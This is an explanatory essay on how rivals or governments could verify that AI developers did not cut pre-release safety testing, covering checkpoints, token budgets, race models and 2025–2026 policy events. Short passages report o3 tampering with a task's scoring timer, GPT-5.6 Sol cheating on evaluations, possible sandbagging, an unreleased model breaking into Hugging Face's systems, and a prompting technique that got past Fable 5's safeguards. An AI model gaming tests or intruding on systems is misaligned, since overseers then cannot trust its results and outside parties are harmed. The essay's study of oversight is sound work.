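# Verifying that a competitor has not shortened its safety testing before release

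## What a rival would need to check, and why

AI developers test a new model before releasing it outside the company, which they call pre-deployment evaluation. They look for dangerous abilities (such as helping with biological weapons or computer break-ins), bad behaviour such as deceiving users, and weaknesses in the safeguards against misuse. Testing takes time and money, so a developer that does less of it can release sooner. A company or government that believes a rival has cut its testing therefore has a reason to cut its own, even if the belief is false. This worry became more concrete in 2025, when the press reported that OpenAI had shortened its testing.

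Verification gives one party evidence that another is keeping a rule, usually by detecting violations. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give an example of a rule that states might want to verify: nobody deploys a powerful model widely until someone has evaluated its risks to international security and judged them manageable. They add that verifying a rule is separate from choosing a useful one. A developer could pass every verification check even if the required safety tests were useless.

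### What the testing consists of

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives an idea of the scale of testing involved. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. This one covers seven areas, including hacking ability, resistance to misuse and the model's own tendency to misbehave. For chemical and biological weapons alone, Anthropic had panels of experts try to plan attacks with the model's help and rate how useful it was. Five biologists with doctorates, paired with specialists in language models, spent 16 hours on an invented crop disease. In other, automated tests, the model worked through virology problems and a program scored its answers.

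Anthropic ran most of these tests itself and brought in outside testers for some. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models, as do third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety work. The *June 2026 Progress Report* from METR, a non-profit evaluator, lists a pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes outside work that confirms a developer's own tests from work that uses new methods or adds expertise the developer lacks. Confirmation is closest to what a rival wants. It can mean rerunning the same tests, which requires a near-identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Forum acknowledges that testers often cannot get these.

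A trained model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. The developer saves copies of the weights during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint (Anthropic calls them snapshots). Training often continues after some of the testing has begun, so testers and customers may get different checkpoints of "the same model".

A rival can check whether two files of model weights are identical by comparing their hashes, or fingerprints. A hash is a short string that a standard program computes from a file. Changing one weight produces a completely different string, yet nobody can work out the weights from the string. Researchers already use hashes on a small scale. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, prints the first eight characters of a prompt file's hash, bb47c133, so that a reader with the released file can confirm which version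 the experiment used. A match does not show that anybody tested either file, and a mismatch does not prove cheating, since saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash.

### Ways to shorten testing

A developer can cut its testing in at least five ways, and they leave quite different traces.

- It can allow fewer days. The traces are dates: when the final checkpoint was ready, when outside testers got access, when the release happened. Everybody sees the release date. The testers know when their own access began, and usually only the company knows when it finished the checkpoint.
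- It can assign fewer staff or fewer chip-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). Staffing records, computing logs and bills would show this, but the company holds them and could alter most of them.
- It can run fewer kinds of test. This is the easiest cut to spot, because a reader can lay the new system card beside the last one. What a gap means is less clear. Anthropic states openly that for models which do not push the frontier it may skip costly work such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a harmful task.
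- It can give testers shallower access. Someone who sees only a model's finished answers learns less than someone who can also read its reasoning or try a version without safeguards. The trace lies in the access agreement and in the testers' memories. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw reasoning, so deep access is possible in practice.
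- It can test an earlier checkpoint than the one it releases. If someone recorded the hash of the tested file, a comparison exposes the switch. If nobody did, an outsider may see nothing at all.

A developer can have a legitimate reason to test an earlier checkpoint. In Anthropic's biology exercises, participants generally used one without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide the model's capabilities. Anthropic calls that checkpoint representative, and it ran its automated tests for the gravest biological threat on the final version. A rule against testing old checkpoints would therefore have to specify how much the model may change between testing and release, and for which tests.

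### Time elapsed and testing effort

Testing effort means how much testing a developer did. Measures of it include calendar time, staff time, computing time, the range of tests and the depth of access. Calendar time is the easiest of these for a rival to observe but the least informative.

Two developers could each spend thirty days on testing, but one might stop the model after a short while on each task while the other allows twenty times as many tokens. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and their number is the usual measure of how much computing a test used. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, estimated how a difference of that size affects results on hacking tasks. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the leading models could succeed four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person about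 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they could succeed at the same rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. In one simulated attack on a network, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The money involved is modest. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular, a run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. The expense comes from the many tasks and the repeats. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so there is no obvious place to stop. On a set of healthcare questions, however, every model levelled off within the usual budget, and AISI suspects that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work.

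*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models make better use of large token budgets than older ones across hacking, mathematics and other subjects. A developer that keeps last year's token limit for this year's model has therefore weakened its testing, even though its procedure is unchanged and the new system card would look just like the old one.

A model can score low because it lacks an ability or because the test was too weak to reveal it, and the difference can determine what the developer must do next. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it first thought its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's safety rules. After more evidence and additional evaluations, it concluded that the model did reach that level, which requires stronger safeguards before release. If OpenAI had stopped testing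 earlier, the case for those safeguards would have been weaker.

A short gap before release can also mislead a rival, so it is a reason to ask questions and little more. Automated tests can run in parallel, so a developer with plenty of chips can fit a month of testing into a few days and lose nothing. Trials with human participants and repairs to the problems that tests find are much harder to speed up. To answer its questions, a rival would want the figures that AISI asks evaluators to publish: token counts, turn limits, cost caps and time limits. Even these figures don't measure the evaluators' skill or effort. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that both matter, because finding the upper limit of a model's ability takes a best-case attempt, with someone working around incidental failures.

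### Why a developer would cut

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the incentive to cut safety mathematically. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

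Suppose none of the n teams knows anybody's capability, even its own. If one team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if μ/(en) exceeds 1. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is one half. With five teams, it is four fifths. Each team responds sensibly to the others, but the outcome is bad for all of them.

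If the same two teams can see each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because the leader drops its precautions whenever the other team is close behind. This result counts against any check that passes along a rival's test scores, since scores reveal capability. It doesn't count against a check that reveals only whether a rival has done its safety testing, because the teams in the model learn about capability and can neither observe nor promise safety.

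Later models differ on whether a higher risk of catastrophe discourages racing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that watch each other and continuously adjust their speed. Both race when the risk of disaster is low, but once it is high enough, racing is no longer a stable outcome and restraint survives. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms hide their progress, so openness about capability helps in this model. This conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' result, probably because their teams choose once and cannot respond when a rival speeds up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when the winner takes nearly everything, a higher risk of catastrophe makes actors rush under a wider range of conditions.

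A developer keeps most of the reward for being early but carries only part of the danger. In an illustrative example from Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three competing labs make as much progress in 18 months as they would in 69 months under a common rule. The labs in this example choose how fast to do research but hold their safety effort fixed, so the figures illustrate the motive to rush and do not measure cuts in testing. Governments face similar pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

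### When cutting stops paying

Let g be what a developer gains by releasing early after shortened testing, L what it loses if someone catches it, and p the chance that someone does. On average the cut is worth g − p × L. It does not pay when

p × L > g.

In a hypothetical case where an early release brings in $400 million and getting caught costs $1 billion, the chance of detection has to exceed 0.4 to deter the developer. At 0.3, the developer still comes out $100 million ahead on average. If getting caught costs only $500 million, the chance has to exceed 0.8, and at $300 million even certain detection fails to deter. Deterrence depends on the developer's own estimate of the chance of detection, so even a good detection method won't deter a developer that doesn't know about it.

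Two independent checks that each catch a cut in testing only 25% of the time will together catch it about 44% of the time, which is just enough in the $1 billion example. False alarms make honesty less attractive, so the probability of detection, p, must be higher. If an honest developer has a 10% chance of facing the same penalty, p must exceed 0.5 instead of 0.4.

This reasoning comes from inspection games, which Dresher and Kuhn introduced in the early 1960s with Cold War arms control in mind (*Inspection games in a mean field setting*, 2015). Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, solves a version for two states that have agreed to pause AI development. In the worked example, a state that secretly advances gains 0.7 units over keeping the agreement but loses 2.2 if it is detected in time, so a detection chance of about 32% is enough to deter it. The only penalty is that the other side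 starts racing again.

A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating a bad bet, but a state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, the two states would need about six times as much monitoring to reduce that to 10%. A rival that fears one disastrous release may care more about the chance that cheating succeeds than about whether it is a bad bet.

L gets less attention than p. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, stops at detection and does not specify the response to a violation. Without a known response, L may be close to zero, in which case no amount of checking would deter violations.

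### Who checks whom, and what they hide

A company has no right to enter a competitor's offices or read its logs, so it must rely on what the competitor publishes or on an outside evaluator that both trust. A competitor caught shortening its tests would mostly lose reputation and customers. An outside evaluator can also depend on the company it tests. The companies that METR has worked with provided access and tokens for its evaluations, and a company that supplies the tokens can influence how much testing it gets.

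A government checking a company can do more than a rival can, if the law lets it demand records and impose fines. It may also know things the company does not, such as classified details of weapons. But it may want its own country's companies to stay ahead, which would make it less willing to reach a finding that delays a release.

No authority above states can order an inspection or collect a fine. Baker and colleagues therefore set a harder standard, requiring a method to work even against a state determined to conceal its violations. A company's own government could help it hide a cut in safety testing. Each state would also need some assurance that the other enforces the rules on its own companies.

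In all three pairings, the party under inspection has legitimate reasons for secrecy. Anyone who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it. Biology testers need a checkpoint without safeguards, which would be even more dangerous if stolen. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra lists checkpoint encryption and stricter isolation among the company's precautions. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to give assessors only the information they need and to protect training data as well as weights.

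The checker also has secrets to protect. A developer that learns the test questions in advance can train its model to pass them, and a government that tests for weapons knowledge would rather not circulate the answers. The problem may be more serious between rival states, since the openness that proves compliance can also show an adversary where to strike. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that this is why arms control is rare, but Gan's calculation leaves the risk out, so the 32% figure accounts for monitoring but not exposure. A rival needs to know only whether the agreed tests were run in full on the released model, through a process that discloses neither the model nor the tests.

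## How outsiders learned of shortened testing in 2025 and 2026

The public first learned of OpenAI's shortened testing on 11 April 2025, when the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI was giving testers only days with its newest models. The main example was o3, a model that reasons in text before it answers, which OpenAI released five days later. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, whose complaints covered testing by both OpenAI's own staff and outside groups. Such reporting needs people willing to risk their jobs, so it depends partly on the law that protects them.

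### The complaints about o3

Testers of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had up to six months. A source quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* said that some of the model's dangerous abilities came to light only two months into testing. Someone with a few days might well have missed them. The comparison with o3 is rough, however, because "up to six months" is the longest that anyone had with GPT-4, while "days" may be the shortest that anyone had with o3.

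Two other complaints concerned which models OpenAI tested rather than how long testing took. OpenAI had committed to testing for biological misuse by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on specialist data to see how dangerous somebody could make it. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, a summary of the newspaper's report, OpenAI had done this only with older and weaker models. Anyone could check this against OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, which gave a fine-tuning result for the older GPT-4o and none for newer models. A former technical employee also called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the model customers get.

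Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that automated tests had saved time and that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It added that nobody had set a standard for how much fine-tuning to do. These points are reasonable, but none contradicts the claim that testers had only days. Outsiders also couldn't check the claim about checkpoints without results from both versions.

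One current tester called OpenAI's cuts to safety testing "reckless" in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in the same article that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do. California and the European Union have since introduced some public disclosure requirements.

### What the o3 testers had to work with

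OpenAI (2025) published the system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini on the day of release. METR's work on the two models "spanned 15 days" and used earlier checkpoints. OpenAI gave METR some of its internal results to help interpret the findings. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* reports that METR's evaluation took three weeks, which agrees with the card if the 15 days were working days.

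METR's 15 days were short compared with six months, but longer than it had for GPT-4.5 two months before, when it received an earlier checkpoint a week before release. The published figures therefore fit the newspaper's claim of a large drop since GPT-4, but they don't show a further drop in the spring of 2025. They also don't cover OpenAI's own staff, who were among the people the newspaper wrote about.

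Even in 15 days, METR found that o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts at a task that asked it to make a piece of code run faster. For instance, it rewrote the timer to record almost no elapsed time. METR could not settle whether o3 sometimes hid its abilities on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. It noticed no sign of this in the model's outputs, but thought that reliable detection would probably require reading the model's internal reasoning, so another month with the same access might not have helped much. METR also thought that testing a model's abilities before release is not enough to manage the risk, however well it is done.

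### What testers said in July 2026

Fifteen months later, testers were making much the same complaint about more than one company. Some told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a connection to the model with other testers, and the developer capped how many requests could pass through it. If four groups share such a connection equally for 15 days, each gets the equivalent of less than four days at the full request rate. A rival that knew only the dates would overestimate how much testing each group could do by a factor of four.

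Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the testing windows were short and access was limited because companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". The people best placed to report a cut in testing may therefore lose their access if they do.

Contracts also restrict what outside testers can disclose. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers, who must get written approval before they publish. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement, so a tester who revealed how many days its contract allowed could be in breach. One excerpt permits researchers to publish results from the publicly released version of a model but expressly excludes results from other versions. A tester under those terms who worked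 only with an early checkpoint would need permission to describe what it found, at least until most of the confidentiality obligations expire after two years.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, whatever their results. METR declines the money, according to its list of *Evaluation reports*, but still works under a confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) said in its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR understood informally that the staff were checking for secrets, and it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

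Access had improved in one respect since o3. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. METR's list of what it received does not include dates. Even with this access, METR could not reliably measure how long a task, in hours of skilled human work, the model can complete half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

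Companies don't cause every shortage in testing. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation firm EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder hacking test around unpublished software flaws. His team would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, questioned the timing of pre-release testing, since a badly behaved model can do damage earlier, during training or internal testing. That month, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

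### What a rival could establish from public documents

System cards are the obvious place to look for evidence of shortened testing. The table compares the o3 card with Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

| | OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 15 days for METR's work | 16 hours for the biologists' crop-disease exercise |
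| Checkpoints | Earlier ones for METR; early ones and launch candidates for outside assessors as a group; a last automated round on the launch candidates | One without refusal training for most biology exercises; the final version for automated tests of the gravest biological threat |
| Outside testers | METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, and the US and British government institutes | Include METR, on AI research and development |

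One of the two time figures is the calendar time of a single outside tester and the other is the working time of a few experts on a single exercise, so a rival could not use them to work out which company tested more. OpenAI also didn't say when METR's 15 days began, so a reader can't tell whether METR finished in time to affect the release decision.

It is a little clearer which checkpoints were tested. The o3 system card confirms that METR tested earlier versions of the model, which is what the former employee had complained about, and that OpenAI reran its automated tests on the launch candidates. A rival could conclude that at least some of the slower, more open-ended testing was done on a model that customers never used. It is still unknown how much that model differed from the released one.

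The developer chooses which of an outside tester's findings to pass on. The section on METR in the o3 card is OpenAI's summary of METR's report. In the later card, Anthropic writes that METR's findings were consistent with its own assessment that the model remains well below its human researchers. A reader who wants more detail depends on METR publishing separately.

The length of a system card doesn't show whether testing was shortened. The Fable card runs to more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside review. In the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's general section on external testing took up less than a page.

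The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside reviewers grade developers, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and its varied work with external testers. That result is compatible with the complaints of 2025, because a company can run many kinds of tests with many partners and still give each of them very little time.

Company announcements can fill in some dates. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) dates OpenAI's provisional finding on Astra's hacking ability to 7 August 2026, and OpenAI announced its final finding on 1 September. A rival could infer that OpenAI spent up to 25 days on evaluations between the two findings. But a significant number of Astra workloads were on hold for part of that time while OpenAI moved them to more secure systems, so OpenAI could have done much less testing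 than the gap suggests. OpenAI now also requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, before staff use it. A rival can't tell from release dates alone how long that evaluation takes.

Outside testers sometimes reveal a gap. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) says that in April 2026 AISI reported that it could not verify GPT-5.5's safeguards in their final configuration. OpenAI replied that its own testing campaigns had confirmed them. AISI's report is better evidence than an anonymous complaint because it comes from a named institute and identifies a specific missing test.

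In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (TNW, 2026) includes a spokesperson's denial that the company had disbanded the team. In both accounts, senior staff handle biology and hacking, but the accounts differ on whether that arrangement still counts as a team. Outsiders can't tell from either one whether OpenAI ran fewer tests.

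### A clause that depends on what rivals do

Four days after the report on o3, OpenAI issued a new version of its safety rules. In a short announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute.

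OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if the rival develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability. In biology, that threshold begins at meaningful help for a novice trying to make a known weapon. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival did so without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own safeguards in that area if it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledges the change, and stays more protective than the rival, with information to back this up.

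The clause covers safeguards and does not permit cuts to testing. But test results determine which safeguards a model needs, so a report that a rival has cut its testing is also a reason to suspect that its safeguards are missing.

OpenAI can check some of that suspicion once a rival's model is on sale by buying access, measuring the model's abilities and trying to get past its safeguards. METR has evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement, so the rival's cooperation isn't essential. OpenAI can't do this with models that the rival uses only internally, though the clause covers those too. It also can't learn this way how well the rival protects a model's weights or how long the rival tested it.

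A second passage in the framework is looser because it doesn't require rigorous confirmation or public acknowledgement. Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create, including "any public evidence" of their safeguards. A rival that publishes little could look less careful than it is, which gives careful developers a reason to publish more.

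One developer's mistake under such a clause can lead others to weaken their safeguards. Suppose developers A and B both have the clause, and both keep their safeguards at 80 on an imaginary scale of 100. A wrongly concludes that B has released a dangerous model with safeguards at 50. A believes that it can drop to 55 and still be more protective than B, and that this would hardly change the overall risk because B has already created most of it. A therefore thinks it meets the clause's conditions, so it drops to 55 and announces the change. B can now respond to a real case of weaker safeguards by dropping to 60. Both developers end up with weaker safeguards, although neither had weakened them before A's mistake.

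The opposite mistake does less harm to everyone except the developer that makes it. If A wrongly believes that B is being careful, A keeps its safeguards at 80 and might lose some customers. The clause would be much safer if B could prove its safeguard level before A acted, and under a strict reading of "rigorously confirm", A would have to wait for that proof. Eight unnamed sources in a newspaper should not meet that standard, but OpenAI would decide whether they do, and it benefits from lower requirements.

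OpenAI was still using its April 2025 framework when it classed Astra as Critical in September 2026. The company had said in August that it was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI could use the rewrite to specify what evidence about a rival would be enough.

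## Government institutes that test models before release

A government institute could give a developer better evidence about a rival than a newspaper's unnamed sources can, because its staff test the unreleased model themselves and have no competing product to sell. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both were called AI Safety Institutes until 2025.

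### What companies agree to hand over

The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed its first agreements with developers in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute and its British counterpart also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

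The companies gave this access voluntarily. In July 2026, laws requiring testing before release were still proposals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Service also said that the 2024 agreements left out some leading developers and did not provide for public reporting on the testing.

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that its existing arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on updated terms. Developers often hand over versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen on classified systems. Neither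 of NIST's announcements gives a minimum number of days for testing.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST doesn't break the total down by company, and it may include tests done after release, so a rival can't use it to tell whether a particular model got less testing than usual. Comparing fingerprints of the tested and released files would not help much either, because they won't match if CAISI tested a version without safeguards.

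UK AISI tests models for misuse in hacking, chemistry and biology, for the ability to act autonomously, and for weak safeguards. It has sometimes had deep access. By September 2025 Anthropic was giving government researchers systems at several stages of development, non-public configurations and data from its safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. This access helps testers attack a model, but they would not learn from it how many days or chip-hours Anthropic had spent on its own tests.

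AISI also depends on companies' consent, as the title of the eWeek article suggests. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, AISI was due to receive it only later. AISI could still find problems then, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before launch.

### The joint tests of 2024

The British and American institutes began by sharing results. In June 2024 the British institute, AISI, tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and passed its findings to the American institute. Stein-Perlman (2024) inferred in a forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, that AISI had only shallow access, since Anthropic would probably have mentioned anything deeper.

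That autumn both institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that they ran "separate but complementary tests" on biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. They published the results on 19 November, four weeks after the release. Their summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, describes the access as lasting "a limited period", without specifying the number of days.

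The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) is more useful for repeating the work, because its appendices describe how US AISI built the automated grader for its safeguard tests and include the grader's prompt.

The institutes then tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December 2024 (*Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*). The tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development. For part of the software work, AISI ran the model as an agent that could take a series of actions to complete a task. The technical report on o1 and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) both refer to "a version of" the model, so the institutes may not have tested exactly what customers got. OpenAI left the institutes' results out of its card.

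These exercises are the clearest precedent for one state testing models from another state's companies before release. British officials tested unreleased American models and published what they found. A rival could also confirm from several sources that the tests had happened. For Claude, it could compare the institutes' reports with Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, which names both institutes.

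But the precedent comes from an easy case, because Britain and the United States are allies, the companies volunteered, and neither government suspected the other of hiding anything.

The two governments were still testing the same models in 2026, though they supplied less of the evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the US government, AISI, private groups and its own staff had spent "thousands of hours in total" attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Anthropic did not break down the hours by group, so the statement does not show how much of the testing AISI did.

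### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump changed the American arrangements on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Two parts of the order are relevant to testing.

- Agencies must develop classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
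- Agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". Trusted partners are organisations that get a model early, for example to protect critical infrastructure.

"Up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so a developer that gave the government access one day ahead would still be within it. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, and the public release may come weeks later. A rival that knew only the public release date could not work out when the government's testing began.

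A May draft of the order allowed a period of up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The signed order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing.

The order gave several security agencies a share of the work instead of making CAISI central, as the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* explains. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes that report, says CAISI was still expected to test models and share its findings inside the government. In a 2026 letter, Senator Budd's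 office asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible.

Keeping the benchmark questions secret stops developers from training their models to pass. But a rival can't see the questions either, so it can't judge whether a pass is meaningful.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could restrict models after their release. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group working on cyber defence. On the afternoon of 12 June, the government directed Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

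The trigger was a report from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that led it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

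The government restored some American organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day, after 19 days. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department cited Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, report them and coordinate future releases. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

The government never published the directive. Its most likely basis is the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Under that law, Commerce can send a company a private letter saying that it needs a licence. Officials have often used such letters for chip sales to China, but in Just Security's view, none was nearly as broad as this directive.

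This episode shows that government testing before release does not guarantee a model's safety, even to the government that did the testing. American officials had spent weeks helping to attack the model's safeguards, yet the government stopped access three days after launch because of something another company found. The directive also cut off access for British testers who had worked on the same safeguards, because they were foreign nationals.

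It also shows that a government can make the penalty L very large. But this penalty followed a flaw in the safeguards, and there is no public sign that officials asked how much testing Anthropic had done. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such attacks, so whether a developer is penalized depends partly on luck, however careful it is. More testing presumably makes a penalty less likely, which gives developers some reason not to shorten it. A rival still shouldn't treat a withdrawal as evidence of shortened testing.

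OpenAI faced milder pressure of the same kind. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and the broad launch followed on 9 July. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the threat of another directive makes the framework voluntary in name only. If Conner is right, a developer gains less by cutting its tests, because it may still have to wait for approval. Outsiders don't know what testing, if any, the government did during those 13 days.

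### A framework that nobody outside can read

On 4 August White House staff went through the finished or nearly finished framework with a group of companies, and the administration decided not to publish it. Most of what is known about the framework comes from people briefed on the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit staff access and log who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release.

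That last request would help with the complaint about o3, whose outside testers had worked on earlier checkpoints. But it is only encouragement, and neither the order nor the leaked details mention recording a fingerprint of the file.

Access logs could also help a rival, or at least someone acting for it, by showing when the review began and whether anyone used the model much during it. But the logs Axios described seem meant to prevent theft, and no leaked detail suggests that anyone would use them to measure testing.

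The framework does not cover models with openly downloadable weights. Rivals can test such a model themselves once it is released, but its developer can't take it back if the tests go badly. The framework also seems likely to leave out many companies with less advanced models.

If a published rule required every developer to give the government the final checkpoint for at least 20 days, OpenAI would know that Anthropic had to meet the same rule and would have less reason to suspect it of cutting its testing short, even without seeing any results. A secret, voluntary framework can't provide this reassurance. Companies that were not briefed on it may decline to take part because they know too little about it, as Semafor reported. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected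 to "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology.

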